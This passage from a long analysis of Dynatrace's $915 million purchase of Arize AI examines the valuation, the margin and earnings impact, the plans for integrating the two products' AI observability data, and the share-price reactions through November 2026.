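The ratio stays at about 18 or higher even if the two corrections that lower it most both apply. The estimate is good enough to show that Dynatrace paid a very high price relative to Arize's sales, but not whether the ratio in August was nearer 20 or 35.

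### How the price compares with Dynatrace's own

Investors valued Dynatrace much lower relative to its ARR. InTickers' *Dynatrace, Inc. (DT) Stock Analysis* gives a share price of $48.97 around 11 August, two days before the announcement. With 293.7 million shares, Dynatrace had a market value of $14.4 billion, or 6.7 times its ARR of $2,136 million at the end of June. A like-for-like comparison with Arize uses the ARR that Dynatrace expected to have in March 2027 without the purchase, which lowers the ratio to 6.1.

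By this measure, a dollar of Arize's ARR cost 3.7 times as much as a dollar of Dynatrace's. Dynatrace spent the equivalent of 6.4% of its market value to raise its ARR by 1.7%.

The comparison makes Arize look slightly more expensive than it was, because Dynatrace's share price is what investors pay for a small holding, and a buyer of the whole company would have had to offer more. With a 30% premium, Dynatrace's ratio would be 7.9. This is still far below Arize's, and only faster growth could justify the gap.

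How much faster can be worked out. At Dynatrace's own ratio of 6.1, a business worth $915 million has ARR of about $151 million. If Arize starts from $41 million in March 2027 and grows at a yearly rate g, the number of years it needs is

t = ln(151/41) / ln(1 + g)

This takes five years at 30% annual growth, three and a half at 45%, and a little under two at 100%. These periods do not account for the return shareholders could have earned elsewhere. If they expect 10% a year, the wait at 45% growth is nearly five years.

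The test is somewhat strict, because a business still growing 45% a year in 2030 would justify a higher ratio than 6.1, and because it counts only Arize's own sales. If owning Arize helped Dynatrace sell more of its existing products, that extra ARR would also count towards the $151 million. The gap between $41 million and $151 million equals 4.6% of the ARR that Dynatrace expected in March 2027. Dynatrace was already growing 16% a year, so it could conceivably close the gap within a few years, though much of that growth would have come without Arize.

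The 45% is the midpoint of McConnell's growth range for AI observability. He gave no year for his $10 billion figure, but the announcement projected that the market would exceed $10 billion by 2030, without saying who made the projection. If the market grew 45% a year to reach $10 billion in 2030, it would be about $3.3 billion in 2027, and an ARR of $41 million would be little more than 1% of that.

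This is a surprisingly small share for a company that Dynatrace called "the category leader". Either the market is split among many vendors or, more likely, the $10 billion covers much more than Arize sells. AI observability, as the announcement describes it, ranges from testing before release to links with the performance of graphics processors and other infrastructure. Most of the money in a market that broad could go to companies such as Datadog and to Dynatrace's existing products rather than to Arize. The projection is therefore a better argument for selling AI monitoring in general than for paying 22 times ARR for an evaluation company.

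### What the margin forecast implies

The other half of the forecast gives a rough idea of what Arize costs to run. Before the deal, Dynatrace expected fiscal 2027 revenue of $2,306 million to $2,320 million. The lost operating profit, at 1.75% of the midpoint, is about $40 million. Daws reported the purchase complete on 2 October, so almost all of that loss would fall in the six months to March 2027.

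This slightly overstates the loss, because Arize also brings in revenue, and a larger revenue figure lowers the margin by itself. If Dynatrace without Arize has revenue R and operating profit P, and Arize adds revenue r and costs c, then

margin = (P + r − c) / (R + r)

At the midpoints of the August forecast, P is $686 million and R is $2,313 million. If Arize's ARR grows to $41 million by March, it would bring in about $19 million of revenue in half a year. For the margin to fall by 1.75 points, Arize would have to lose about $35 million on costs of about $54 million.

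For a company of 200 people, that comes to $540,000 per employee at a yearly rate, excluding share awards. Salaries alone are unlikely to explain it. The forecast may also include large bills for cloud computing and for the models that judge customers' traces, or new staff whom Dynatrace planned to hire to build and sell the combined product. The difference matters because Dynatrace can slow hiring more easily than it can stop running customers' evaluations.

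Fiscal 2027 also looks better because it includes only half a year of Arize's losses. At the same pace, Arize would lose about $70 million in fiscal 2028. If Arize's revenue reached $50 million that year and the rest of Dynatrace grew 15% with an unchanged margin, the overall margin would fall again, from 27.9% to about 26.5%. To hold it at 27.9%, Dynatrace would have to cut Arize's annual loss to about $33 million. The promised margin increase in fiscal 2028 therefore depends on Arize's sales growing much faster than its costs, or on savings elsewhere.

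The 175 basis points exclude some costs of the purchase, such as the new share awards and the gradual write-down of purchased technology, because the forecast is for the non-GAAP margin. If the $100 million of replacement awards vested evenly over three years and all counted as pay, they would add about $17 million to GAAP costs in the first six months. Operating margin also excludes lost interest. At an assumed rate of 4%, $815 million in the bank would have earned Dynatrace about $16 million over the same period.

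These amounts are also estimates, and they depend on some of the same assumptions as the ARR figure. "Approximately 175" could mean 160 or 190. Arize's half-year revenue could be a few million dollars higher or lower, but even with no revenue from Arize, the estimated loss would rise only from $35 million to $40 million.

### How investors and analysts reacted

Dynatrace announced the deal on a Thursday morning, before an 8:30 call with investors. Its shares closed that day at $50.75, judging by the next day's report in MT Newswires' *Dynatrace's Arize Acquisition Seen to Accelerate Organic Growth, RBC Capital Markets Says*. On Friday they traded at $49.78, down 1.9%.

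The Friday fall took about $285 million off Dynatrace's market value, a little under a third of what it had agreed to pay for Arize. This doesn't show how much investors thought Dynatrace had overpaid. The shares were still slightly above their price of around 11 August, and a move of 1.9% is small for this stock, which had 15 moves of more than 5% in the year to mid-September, according to StockStory's *Why Dynatrace (DT) Stock Is Trading Up Today* (2026). The jump after the August results was a much clearer sign of investors' opinion than any move after the announcement.

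Dynatrace's shares closed at $55.17 on 15 September, well above their price in the week of the agreement. StockStory attributed that day's rise to a new partnership with Sopra Steria, a European IT services company, and to UBS analyst Radi Sultan repeating his buy rating and $65 price target. The higher price therefore doesn't show that investors had come to approve of the purchase.

The investment bank RBC Capital Markets made the fullest case for the deal. Its analysts wrote that Arize filled specific gaps in Dynatrace's plans, including evaluating language models, detecting hallucinations and monitoring drift, and would add to Dynatrace's own work over the previous 18 months. They also expected the deal to improve Dynatrace's access to developers, the open-source community and startups whose whole business is built on AI. They thought Arize could eventually help Dynatrace's margin as well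 as its growth.

RBC also reported management's plan to sell Arize's tools to Dynatrace's large corporate customers and Dynatrace's monitoring to Arize's customers. Selling Arize's tools is the more promising half. Dynatrace already has contracts with those companies and salespeople who deal with them, and some could try Arize without a separate purchase if Dynatrace let them use their committed yearly spend for it. Selling Dynatrace's monitoring means persuading Arize's customers to replace the software that monitors their servers, which is a much bigger decision. The people who chose Arize are often AI developers who don't make that decision.

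RBC named integration as the main remaining risk. It kept its recommendation and its price target of $59, about 19% above Friday's price. The unchanged target suggests that its analysts thought the benefits roughly covered the cost, although they wrote the note within a day of the announcement and may not have included a new valuation.

The purchase conflicted with another argument for owning the shares. Just before the deal, InTickers rated Dynatrace a "strong buy" and described it as an undervalued, profitable company supported by buybacks and "activist-led margin expansion". Shareholders who had bought for that reason now faced a lower margin for at least a year, in return for growth that would take several years to confirm. The deal looked better for shareholders who mainly wanted faster growth.

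NAND Research supported the deal, but two of its cautions bear on the price. Good evaluation depends on criteria written for a particular business and adjusted continually, so Arize's methods may not transfer easily to every industry that Dynatrace serves. A bank and an airline need different criteria, and if Arize's staff have to help each customer develop them, sales will grow more slowly and cost more than ordinary software sales. NAND also expects Dynatrace's early advantage to shrink, because the other large monitoring vendors reached the same view of the market at about the same time. Both problems would make it harder for Arize to grow about 45% a year for several years, which it must do for the price to pay off.

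NAND was less concerned about integration, citing Dynatrace's record of absorbing small, specialised companies. That record is only modest evidence that Arize will integrate smoothly, because Arize cost nine times as much as Bindplane, and Dynatrace had owned Bindplane for only about four months when it agreed to buy Arize.

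## How the two products are meant to work together

Dynatrace wants engineers to be able to trace a model's wrong answer back to the server fault that led to it. Arize's tools record the answer, and Dynatrace's record the server's activity. Joining the two records depends on how Dynatrace collects, stores and connects its data.

### OneAgent, Grail and Smartscape

OneAgent is a program that customers install on their servers to collect telemetry. It is not an AI agent, since software engineers have long used "agent" for any small program that runs in the background and reports to a central system. As OneAgent finds an application's parts and the connections between them, Dynatrace adds them to a map called Smartscape.

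For the online shop, the map would show that the website calls the chat assistant, the assistant calls a document store (the database that holds the shop's policies), and the store runs on a particular server. Since February 2026, the map can also include cloud components without OneAgent installed, according to Dynatrace's *The new Smartscape*. This helps companies that rent their document store, though the map shows only that the store exists and what connects to it, not what happens during each search.

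Grail is the database that holds the logs, metrics, traces and other records. Engineers can load data into it before defining the fields, which many databases don't allow, and decide how to read the data when they run a query. Dynatrace calls this approach schema-on-read. It suits AI traces because their field names are still changing, although a query may have to look for both the old and new names.

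Grail groups records by time into packets of about 1 GB, and nobody can change a record once it is stored. Dynatrace explains that deleting one record requires rewriting the whole packet. This affects evaluations because a judge scores a reply after the model has written it. Arize AX adds the score to the existing span, but Grail would have to store it as a new record with the span's identifier.

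### How Dynatrace infers a root cause

Dynatrace's root cause engine, long known as Davis, is now part of Dynatrace Intelligence. It works from events, which are single anomalies such as a crashed process or a metric crossing a threshold. When an event suggests a fault, the engine opens a "problem", follows the connections on the Smartscape map, and adds other events that appear related. It then ranks the possible causes. According to Dynatrace's *Root cause analysis concepts*, this usually takes up to three minutes, and by default engineers get no alert until it finishes.

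Timing alone can be misleading. In Dynatrace's example, a booking service slows down just after a verification service that it calls. The timing suggests that the verification service is the cause, but if the booking service has often been slow before, it may have a fault of its own. The map rules out components that the booking service does not depend on, but the booking service depends on the verification service whichever one is at fault. The engine therefore also uses data from individual requests and from the code.

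In TechTarget's *Dynatrace bets on causal intelligence for AI observability* (2026), the Omdia analyst Torsten Volk gives the example of an AI agent that treats a jump in an online shop's traffic as a threat. With Dynatrace's data, the agent could see that a marketing campaign had gone live 30 minutes earlier and that the visitors were real customers, so slowing their traffic would hurt sales.

Volk calls the engine's reasoning deterministic, meaning that the same data always leads to the same conclusion. But if the map is missing a connection, the engine may name the wrong cause every time, and Dynatrace promises only the "most probable" cause. Volk also wants to see results from real customers before judging how close Dynatrace is to running systems without human help.

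### What Dynatrace's AI monitoring already covered

Volk's remark that Dynatrace's existing AI monitoring covered only "standard metrics" does not match Dynatrace's own pages. Dynatrace's app covered more than 20 AI technologies and showed prompts as well as cost, errors and delays, according to its release notes. It also had an Evaluations tab and a tool called dt-evals, and Dynatrace advertised scoring by AI models, with alerts when quality fell.

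APMdigest reported that Dynatrace had earlier launched "guardrails" to help customers recognise hallucinations, personal data leaks and attempts to misuse a model. Dynatrace displays warnings produced by the companies that provide the models, and says it does not enforce guardrails itself.

Volk's description is therefore too narrow. NAND Research more accurately says that Dynatrace had some ability to assess models but had not developed it as deeply as Arize had. Dynatrace's later decision to retire dt-evals in favour of Arize AX supports this view. Dynatrace would also have had little reason to pay $915 million for Arize's evaluation tool if it had thought its own was nearly as good.

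### A lost sale, link by link

Suppose a scheduled job starts rebuilding the search index of the shop's document store at two o'clock on a Friday and keeps the server's disk busy. Searches that normally take a tenth of a second now take six seconds. A customer asks the chat assistant whether a $90 pair of shoes can arrive by Saturday. The assistant's search for the delivery policy times out after two seconds, so it sends the question to the model without the policy. The model answers that delivery takes three to five days, although the shop offers next-day delivery. The customer believes the answer and leaves.

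| What happened | Main record | What connects it to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| The indexing job keeps the disk busy | Dynatrace | The server's place on the Smartscape map, and the time |
| The document search slows to six seconds | Dynatrace | Trace identifier |
| The assistant stops waiting and gets no document | Both | Trace identifier |
| The model guesses the delivery time | Arize | Trace and span identifiers |
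| A judge marks the answer as unsupported | Arize | Session identifier |
| The customer leaves without buying | Dynatrace | |

An engineer using only Dynatrace would see a busy disk and slow searches, but she might reasonably let the job finish because every customer still got a reply. A developer using only Arize would see that the model guessed because the search returned nothing, and that the judge rejected the answer, but he wouldn't know why the store was slow. He might raise the time limit from two seconds to five. The search takes six, so it would still fail, and customers would wait longer.

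If the assistant passes the trace identifier to the document store, anyone can use it to match the spans from both programs, even when they are in different databases. Dynatrace's training exercise *Lab 2* has students examine the document search and the model call as spans in Dynatrace, so part of this already worked without Arize.

The identifier is easy to lose. Arize's recording library and OneAgent might each start their own trace, giving one request two identifiers. A developer might put searches in a queue and forget to copy the identifier into it. Sampling can also break the match. If each system keeps a random 10% of traces, only about 10 of every 1,000 chats will be in both. If both choose by a shared rule based on the identifier, they will keep the same 100.

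Even a perfect trace does not cover the whole chain from the busy disk to the lost sale. The disk reading is not tied to any single request, so Dynatrace has to connect it through the map. A customer who closes the page sends no further requests in that trace, so the shop needs a session identifier in both its chat and website records to connect the chat to the lost sale.

One customer leaving also proves little, since most visitors to a shop don't buy anything. Suppose 500 customers got answers written without documents that afternoon and 8% of them bought something, compared with 12% of 500 customers whose searches worked. The difference suggests 20 lost sales, worth $1,800 at $90 each. But the 95% confidence interval runs from one or two lost sales to nearly 40, and the two groups may have asked different kinds of questions. Dynatrace says the combined product will connect an agent's success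 or failure to "a measurable business result". The product can supply the data for this comparison, but an analyst will still have to decide whether the comparison is fair.

### The promised integration and Bluebox

In its August announcement, Dynatrace said its customers "will gain" continuous coverage from experiments to live use, with evaluations connected to the performance of applications and servers. Its longer explanation was more cautious, saying the combination was "expected" to let engineers see judge scores beside delays, errors and costs, compare an agent's test results with its behaviour in live use, and turn live failures into new tests.

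In Arize's announcement, Lopatecki gave a technical reason for joining the products, which is that an agent's prompts now sit in the same code repository as ordinary software and its tools mix prompts with code. The lost sale fits his argument because the best fix is probably in ordinary code. When a search fails, the assistant should tell the customer that it cannot currently check delivery times and link to the delivery page.

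Bluebox, Dynatrace's tool for automating software development, is meant to make such repairs. Under the plan Volk described to TechTarget, Dynatrace supplies the telemetry, Arize evaluates and refines what the model writes, and Bluebox uses findings from both to fix the agent. Bluebox could write the code for the shop's new message. A developer could then run an experiment in AX with the document search switched off to check that the assistant no longer guesses.

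Arize, however, has its own repair tools. In September, its home page advertised Signal, a tool that finds faults and proposes fixes. Lopatecki also mentioned Arize Managed Agents and described both products as long-running agents that fix a customer's systems. Dynatrace will have to decide whether Signal and Bluebox do different jobs or one replaces the other.

Automatic repair also needs rules about when a person must approve a change. In Dynatrace's survey of people who lead work on AI agents, 45% said they lacked clear rules for when agents could act alone. A judge that wrongly flags good replies could trigger repairs to an assistant that was working properly, so the shop would be wise to have a developer approve each change at first.

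Little of this integration had reached customers by early December 2026. *Dynatrace Acquires Arize to Expand AI Observability* (Jamison, 2026) reported that Dynatrace would add Arize's capabilities to its own products "over time" and gave no dates.

| Part of the plan | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Phoenix and Arize AX as separate, supported products | Available |
| Arize AX as the evaluation tool for Dynatrace customers | Available, and recommended by Dynatrace |
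| One set of OpenInference recording code for Phoenix and Dynatrace | Available, according to Dynatrace |
| Proposed fixes from Arize Signal | Available |
| Judge scores beside server data in a single product | Planned |
| Automatic feedback from live failures to tests, across both products | Planned |
| Bluebox repairs based on both companies' data | Planned; Bluebox was in private preview in August |

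The most concrete change was in Dynatrace's documentation, where Dynatrace now tells customers to run evaluations in Arize AX. It is retiring dt-evals and the Evaluations tab, but scores that dt-evals has already written will stay in Grail until the customer's storage period ends. Customers get a better evaluation tool, but unless AX also sends its scores to Grail, this first step towards a combined product may temporarily separate new scores from the server data.

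### Whether Arize's data moves into Grail

NAND Research considers it an open question how deeply Dynatrace will integrate the two products. It argues that if Dynatrace only links them, customers will have connected tools that still work separately.

A link may be enough to investigate one bad answer. A developer who finds the delivery answer in AX could click through to the same trace in Dynatrace and see the slow search. A link is much less useful for questions about many requests, such as whether replies fail more often when a search takes over two seconds. To answer that, someone has to combine the scores and the search times.

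Moving everything into Grail would be a mistake, because developers constantly edit their test sets, prompts and human labels, and Grail is built for records that never change. Dynatrace's documentation contrasts Grail with conventional databases, which handle frequent updates. It would make more sense to copy the scores and identifiers into Grail and leave the editable material in AX. The shop could also keep the full text of its chats out of Grail, so it would have one less copy to protect and delete.

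Putting scores into the root-cause engine is harder than storing them. The engine treats events as separate problems if they start more than five minutes apart, and a fall in quality can take longer than that to detect. With 100,000 chats a day and a judge that scores 10% of them, the shop gets about 35 scores every five minutes. If the slow document store doubled the share of replies that the judge flags, from 13.5% to 27%, the number of flags in that time would rise from about five to about nine. But an alarm set at nine would also go off by chance in about 4% of five-minute periods, or 11 times a day.

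The shop could wait for more scores, but then the quality alarm might start too late to be grouped with the disk alarm. Dynatrace could date the event from the first bad scores, as it already does for other metrics, or match individual traces instead of alarms. Either should work, but engineers would have to design and test it, because copying Arize's data into Grail would not be enough.

### Phoenix's future

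Dynatrace has said that it "intends to support Phoenix" and help maintain OpenInference, Arize's shared naming conventions for AI traces, but this statement commits it to very little. Arize published a new version of Phoenix on 21 November, several weeks after the purchase closed. The release is better evidence of continued support, but a new owner would be unlikely to change course that quickly.

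Dynatrace has a commercial reason to maintain Phoenix, because the free tool reaches developers whom Dynatrace's salespeople usually do not. Dhinakaran told Weston's outlet that more than 4,000 enterprises used Phoenix. Few of them would be likely to try Dynatrace's paid products if it neglected Phoenix.

The greater risk is that Dynatrace maintains Phoenix but reserves the best new features for AX. In its September guide, Arize already says that a company can run Phoenix in production permanently, but calls AX the more mature choice for high volumes, detailed access controls and formal support. This policy predates the acquisition and is common among companies that offer both a free and a paid product. But Dynatrace now has to recover a high purchase price, which gives it more reason to limit new features to AX.

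Phoenix's users can keep the versions they already have, or copy the code and develop it themselves if they dislike a later change. However, Phoenix's licence forbids anyone from selling such a copy as a hosted service. That removes the most obvious way to pay for maintaining it, so a community version would probably depend on volunteers or on large companies that need it internally. OpenInference's users are better protected because its licence has no such restriction.

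Dynatrace's record with open-source software is good but only partly relevant to Phoenix. Dynatrace's *Building in the open* describes the company as an active contributor that reviews code and chairs working groups. Dynatrace also helped start OpenFeature, a shared standard for feature flags. According to APMdigest's *Dynatrace Joins Forces with Technology Leaders to Launch OpenFeature*, Dynatrace and five other companies submitted it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a neutral body. But OpenFeature helps several vendors' products work together, whereas Phoenix provides for free much of what customers pay for in AX. Submitting Phoenix to a similar foundation would reassure users far more than another statement of support, though Dynatrace would give up some control over a product it has just bought.

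### Arize for Datadog and Splunk customers

A company that monitors its servers with Datadog or Splunk can keep using Arize. Dynatrace promised that Arize's products would keep operating independently after the purchase and that nothing would change "immediately". AI Engineer's *From Signal to PR* notes that OpenInference works with other tools that accept OpenTelemetry data, so the company could send its traces to both AX and Datadog and match them by trace identifier, much as it would with Dynatrace.

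How well this will work in a few years is less certain. Dynatrace calls Arize "stack-agnostic", but the term refers to AI frameworks and model providers, so it doesn't guarantee equal treatment for rival monitoring companies. If Dynatrace builds the link between judge scores and server faults inside Grail, Arize customers who use Datadog will keep the product they bought but won't get that link, so Dynatrace's customers will have a better version.

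NAND Research expects these companies to choose between moving their monitoring to Dynatrace and keeping Arize as a separate layer. Most have little reason to choose soon, because replacing the software that monitors every server is a large project and the combined features that might justify it do not exist yet. They can protect themselves with little effort by making sure their own code passes trace identifiers correctly, which will help with any vendor.

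Combining the two products is harder for customers of Dynatrace Managed, a version for companies that keep their monitoring data on their own infrastructure. In the Dynatrace forum post *Arize AX AI Acquisition & Integration Roadmap for Dynatrace Managed Environments*, the user Aboud1 asked whether Arize's tools would run on Dynatrace Managed, whether prompts and replies could stay inside the company's network, and how AI traces would connect to existing ones. Arize's guide says companies can either rent AX or run it in their own environment, but it doesn't explain how a private copy would connect to Dynatrace Managed.

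### Prices

Dynatrace did not say in its August statements what customers would pay for the combined product. It promised that existing commitments would remain in place, which protects Arize's customers until their contracts are up for renewal. Arize still had its own pricing page in September. NAND Research argues that AX customers will need clear answers about licences and prices during the transition.

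Storing the same traces twice would cost far less than having a large model judge even a tenth of them. What matters most to customers is therefore how Dynatrace charges for evaluations and whether they can use their committed annual spend on them. If evaluations require a separate contract, customers who relied on dt-evals may pay more for a function they already had.

Combining the bills could also make prices harder to compare. A company might get a large discount on AX for moving its server monitoring to Dynatrace, then find it expensive to leave. Customers who want to be able to leave later can ask for a separate price for AX, even if they buy both products together.

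### Evaluation criteria for different industries

Some of Arize's checks should transfer well between industries, despite NAND Research's doubt about using the company's methods that way. For example, a rule that the assistant must not answer a policy question after a failed document search would work for a shop, a bank or an airline. Dynatrace's data could make this rule more useful by showing why the search failed.

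Criteria about the content of an answer transfer less well. A bank cannot use the shop's labelled examples to test a judge of mortgage advice. Even a judge that worked equally well in both businesses would need different settings, because mistakes have different costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs w, and withholding a correct answer costs r. If withholding a wrong answer costs nothing, a company should withhold a reply when the probability that it is wrong exceeds

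r / (w + r)

If withholding a good reply costs the shop $5 and sending a wrong one costs it $20, it should withhold replies that are more than 20% likely to be wrong. If sending a wrong reply costs the bank $500 and withholding a good one also costs $5, its threshold is about 1%.

Arize's tools let each customer write its own criteria and choose its own thresholds, which is a fair answer to NAND's doubt about the technology. But the customer still needs experts who can recognise a wrong answer and label enough examples. The site reliability engineers who use Dynatrace can rarely do that for a subject like mortgage advice, so even if the two products merge completely, the customer will have to involve people who have never used either one.

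## Completion in October and the first results in November 2026

Dynatrace completed its purchase of Arize on 1 or 2 October 2026, most likely on Thursday the 1st. Daws reported the completion shortly after 8 a.m. Boston time on the 2nd, and other coverage also dates it to October. Dynatrace had forecast that the deal would close by the end of September or in early October.

Some reports put the completion seven weeks too early. SignalBase, a site that tracks company deals, wrote in August that the deal "has been completed". Constellation Research wrote on 13 August that Dynatrace "acquired" Arize, although regulators had not yet finished their reviews. That day, Dynatrace still called the deal a "proposed acquisition".

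Dynatrace's second fiscal quarter ended on 30 September, before the purchase closed in October, so Arize adds nothing to that quarter's revenue or ARR, and its technology and goodwill do not belong on the quarter-end balance sheet. The December quarter's accounts will be the first to include them, so the $915 million is still the announced price, before adjustments. Goodwill made up 62% of what Dynatrace paid for Bindplane, and the same share of the $815 million in cash for Arize would be about $500 million.

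### The September quarter

Dynatrace published its results on 3 November. According to International Business Times' *Dynatrace Stock Tumbles 15% as Profit Outlook Cut Overshadows Strong Second Quarter* (2026), revenue rose 17% to $579.9 million, above the $568.0 million analysts had expected. Adjusted earnings were 54 cents a share, above the analysts' estimate of 49 cents given in Wallace's *Dynatrace (NYSE:DT) Posts Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.05 EPS* (2026). ARR rose 16% to $2.21 billion, in line with expectations.

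Free cash flow fell to 7.3% of revenue, or about $42 million, from 54.7% in the June quarter. Most of that drop is probably due to when customers pay, and Dynatrace's August forecast already assumed much weaker quarters after June. The margin had also swung widely before. It was 39.9% in the March quarter, according to StockStory's *Dynatrace's (NYSE:DT) Q2 CY2026 Sales Beat Estimates, Stock Jumps 10.3%* (2026).

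Dynatrace also added $1 billion to its share buyback programme. At the 3 November closing price, that would buy about 21 million shares, or 7% of the company. Dynatrace would have to borrow to finish the buyback quickly, because it had just spent most of its cash on Arize and $1 billion is about 20 months of free cash flow at the forecast rate.

### The new forecasts

Dynatrace raised its revenue forecast for fiscal 2027 but lowered its forecasts for adjusted earnings and free cash flow. The August earnings range below is from Ryder's *Dynatrace (NYSE:DT) Updates FY 2027 Earnings Guidance* (2026), and the November ranges are from StockStory's *Why Dynatrace (DT) stock is trading lower today* (2026).

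| Fiscal 2027 | Forecast of 5 August, without Arize | Forecast of 3 November, with Arize | Change at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,306 million to $2,320 million | Raised | Up |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $1.97 to $1.99 | $1.88 to $1.90 | Down 4.5% |
| Adjusted free cash flow | $610 million to $615 million | $600 million to $605 million | Down 1.6% |

Dynatrace almost had to raise its revenue forecast for the year. It expected revenue of $591 million to $596 million in the December quarter. If revenue then stayed level in the March quarter, the year's total would be about $2,321 million, above the range it had forecast in August.

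Unless the increase is fairly large, it is weak evidence about the older business. Revenue in the September quarter was about $12 million more than Dynatrace had forecast, and Arize should bring in roughly $19 million by March, based on the August estimate of its ARR. Together, these amounts would raise the midpoint of the August forecast from $2,313 million to about $2,344 million. A new forecast below that level would mean that Dynatrace expected slightly less from its existing products in the second half than it had in August.

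### How much of the profit cut came from Arize

International Business Times reports that analysts linked part of the weaker profit outlook to Arize, but it gives no amount and does not attribute the link to Dynatrace's managers. Dynatrace's August forecast of a cut of about 1.75 points to the operating margin is a better guide. It implies an operating loss at Arize of about $35 million in the half-year to March.

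Adjusted earnings per share also reflect the interest that Dynatrace lost by paying $815 million in cash. From October to March, that is about $16 million at an assumed rate of 4%, $12 million at 3%, or $20 million at 5%. If Dynatrace borrowed any of the money, the figure would be higher, because borrowing usually costs more than cash earns.

The 9-cent cut to the full-year forecast understates how much the outlook for the second half fell, because the September quarter was better than expected. Dynatrace earned $1.02 a share in the first half, so the new full-year midpoint of $1.89 leaves 87 cents for the second half. If Dynatrace had expected the same 49 cents as analysts for the September quarter, its August forecast implied about $1.01 for the second half. The second-half outlook therefore fell by about 14 cents a share, or $41 million after tax on 290 million shares.

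Arize can account for all of it. The table starts from the August forecast and assumes a 20% tax rate.

| Step | Cents per share |
|---|---|
| Midpoint of the August forecast | 198.0 |
| Better September quarter | +5.0 |
| Arize's operating loss of $35 million | −9.7 |
| Lost interest of $16 million | −4.5 |
| **Expected new forecast** | **188.8** |
| **Midpoint of the November forecast** | **189.0** |

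A match this close is partly luck. With a loss of $30 million to $40 million, interest rates of 3% to 5%, and tax rates of 15% to 25%, Arize's effect could be from 11 to 18 cents. Dynatrace might also have delayed some spending from September to later months, which would make the September quarter look better and the rest of the year worse. Still, the cut is about the size implied by the August announcement, so it gives no sign that Arize was costing more than Dynatrace had planned.

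Dynatrace expected adjusted earnings of 44 to 45 cents a share for the December quarter, down from 54 cents in the September quarter. Half of Arize's estimated effect is 7 cents, which would explain most of the drop.

The cut to free cash flow was $10 million, much less than the $51 million of pre-tax operating losses and lost interest. Arize's customers may pay for a year in advance, which would bring in cash before the revenue is earned. Or Dynatrace may have expected more cash from its other products. Either way, the cut is too small to be worrying.

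### Growth with Arize and without it

All the growth that Dynatrace reported in November came from the business it had before buying Arize, including Bindplane, which contributed about 0.7 percentage points of the 16% increase in ARR.

ARR growth had been 17% in the June quarter, both as reported and without currency changes, according to Dynatrace's *Investor Relations* page. Because Dynatrace rounds these figures to whole percentages, the slowdown could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly two points. In dollars, ARR rose by about $74 million in three months. To reach the August forecast without Arize, Dynatrace needed to add another $149 million to $169 million by the end of March, or $75 million to $85 million a quarter, which was only slightly faster than its recent pace.

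The comparison becomes harder from October. If Arize's ARR was on course to reach $41 million in March and was growing by 45% to 100% a year, it was between $29 million and $34 million when the deal closed. Dynatrace could add that to its total immediately, without making a sale. Only the remaining $7 million to $12 million would come from growth under Dynatrace's ownership.

A higher growth rate in the next two quarters would therefore be little evidence by itself that sales are speeding up. If Dynatrace reports ARR growth of 18% for March 2027, about two points will come from Arize, and the rest of the company will have grown by 16%, the same as in fiscal 2026. Investors will need a growth figure that excludes Arize, like the one excluding Bindplane that Dynatrace gave in August.

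The revenue forecast for the December quarter was weaker than it looked. Its midpoint of $593.5 million was slightly below the $594.8 million that analysts expected, even though it should include Arize for the first time. If Arize contributes $9 million, the rest of Dynatrace would bring in about $584.5 million, only 0.8% more than in the September quarter. Three months earlier, Dynatrace had forecast a quarterly rise of 2.3%, and revenue rose by 4.6%. Dynatrace tends to forecast cautiously, and it met or beat expectations in all of the last eight periods tracked by Equibles, a financial data site. But caution alone does not explain why the new forecast was weaker than the previous one. Currency changes might explain some of the difference.

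### Why the shares fell

Dynatrace's shares closed at $55.13 on Monday 2 November. They fell 14.9% to $46.91 on Tuesday morning, recovered to $48.75 by early afternoon, and then fell again. The next day's price on 24/7 Wall St.'s *Dynatrace (DT) Stock Price, News & Analysis* implies a Tuesday close of about $47.03, down 14.7% for the day and 4% below the price just before the Arize announcement.

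Tuesday's fall took about $2.35 billion off Dynatrace's market value, more than two and a half times the price of Arize. If investors had decided that Arize was worth nothing, the loss would have been about $3.16 a share, or 39% of the fall. Adding two years of losses at $70 million a year before tax would bring the total to $3.64 a share. The purchase could explain the rest of the fall only if it also changed how investors valued Dynatrace's other business.

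In August, Dynatrace lowered its revenue forecast by 0.6% and raised its earnings forecast, and the shares jumped. In November, it raised its revenue forecast and lowered its earnings forecast, and the shares fell. Two days are not much evidence, but this suggests that many shareholders cared more about profit than sales. Some, including Starboard, had bought the shares expecting higher margins, though Starboard also wanted faster growth. They could have taken the November forecast as a sign that Dynatrace's managers would put growth first.

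The margin forecast had been public since August, which weakens this explanation. According to StockStory, the shares reached their highest close of the past year, $65.25, in October, about two months after Dynatrace warned that Arize would lower its margin. Investors who were paying $65 either accepted the warning or had not yet included it in their estimates. Analysts sometimes wait for a deal to close before they change their figures, which would explain how a predictable cut could surprise them and why the December quarter's earnings forecast was below their estimates.

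The weak revenue forecast for the December quarter is more likely to have been new information. Analysts could not have worked it out in August, and it raises doubts about the business that produces nearly all of Dynatrace's profit. The slower ARR growth raises the same doubts, although analysts had expected that figure. Most of the fall in the share price came from investors paying a lower multiple of the year's forecast earnings, about 25 times by Tuesday's close compared with about 28 times before the results. Press coverage mainly blamed the cuts to earnings and cash flow, but the earnings cut is only 4.5%.

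Dynatrace's shares had already fallen 15.5% from their October high by the day before the results. International Business Times attributes the final week of that decline to a general fall in software stocks and to investors reducing their risk before the announcement. Investors' nervousness could have made the reaction to the results larger. A new partnership with the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, announced on Monday, did not prevent it.

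Datadog's shares fell about 14% on Wednesday 4 November, too late to have caused Dynatrace's fall. Both falls could have come from a common worry about monitoring companies, such as more competition or customers' efforts to reduce their bills, but the evidence for this is weak. Dynatrace's shares were down only nine cents on Wednesday afternoon, at $46.94. They should have fallen further if Datadog's fall had revealed a new problem that both companies shared, unless investors had already allowed for it on Tuesday.

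The planned retirement of Dynatrace's finance chief, Jim Benson, explains even less, because investors had known about it since 5 August and the shares rose sharply that day.

On Wednesday, 24/7 Wall St. listed an analyst price target of $65.62, about 40% above the share price. This offers limited reassurance because some analysts had probably not yet revised their targets after the results.

### The investor day

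Dynatrace plans to hold an investor day in Las Vegas on 16 February 2027 to explain how it will reach its long-term financial targets. Its main existing target is the "Rule of 50" for fiscal 2029, about four points above the total that the August forecasts, adjusted for Arize, imply for fiscal 2027.

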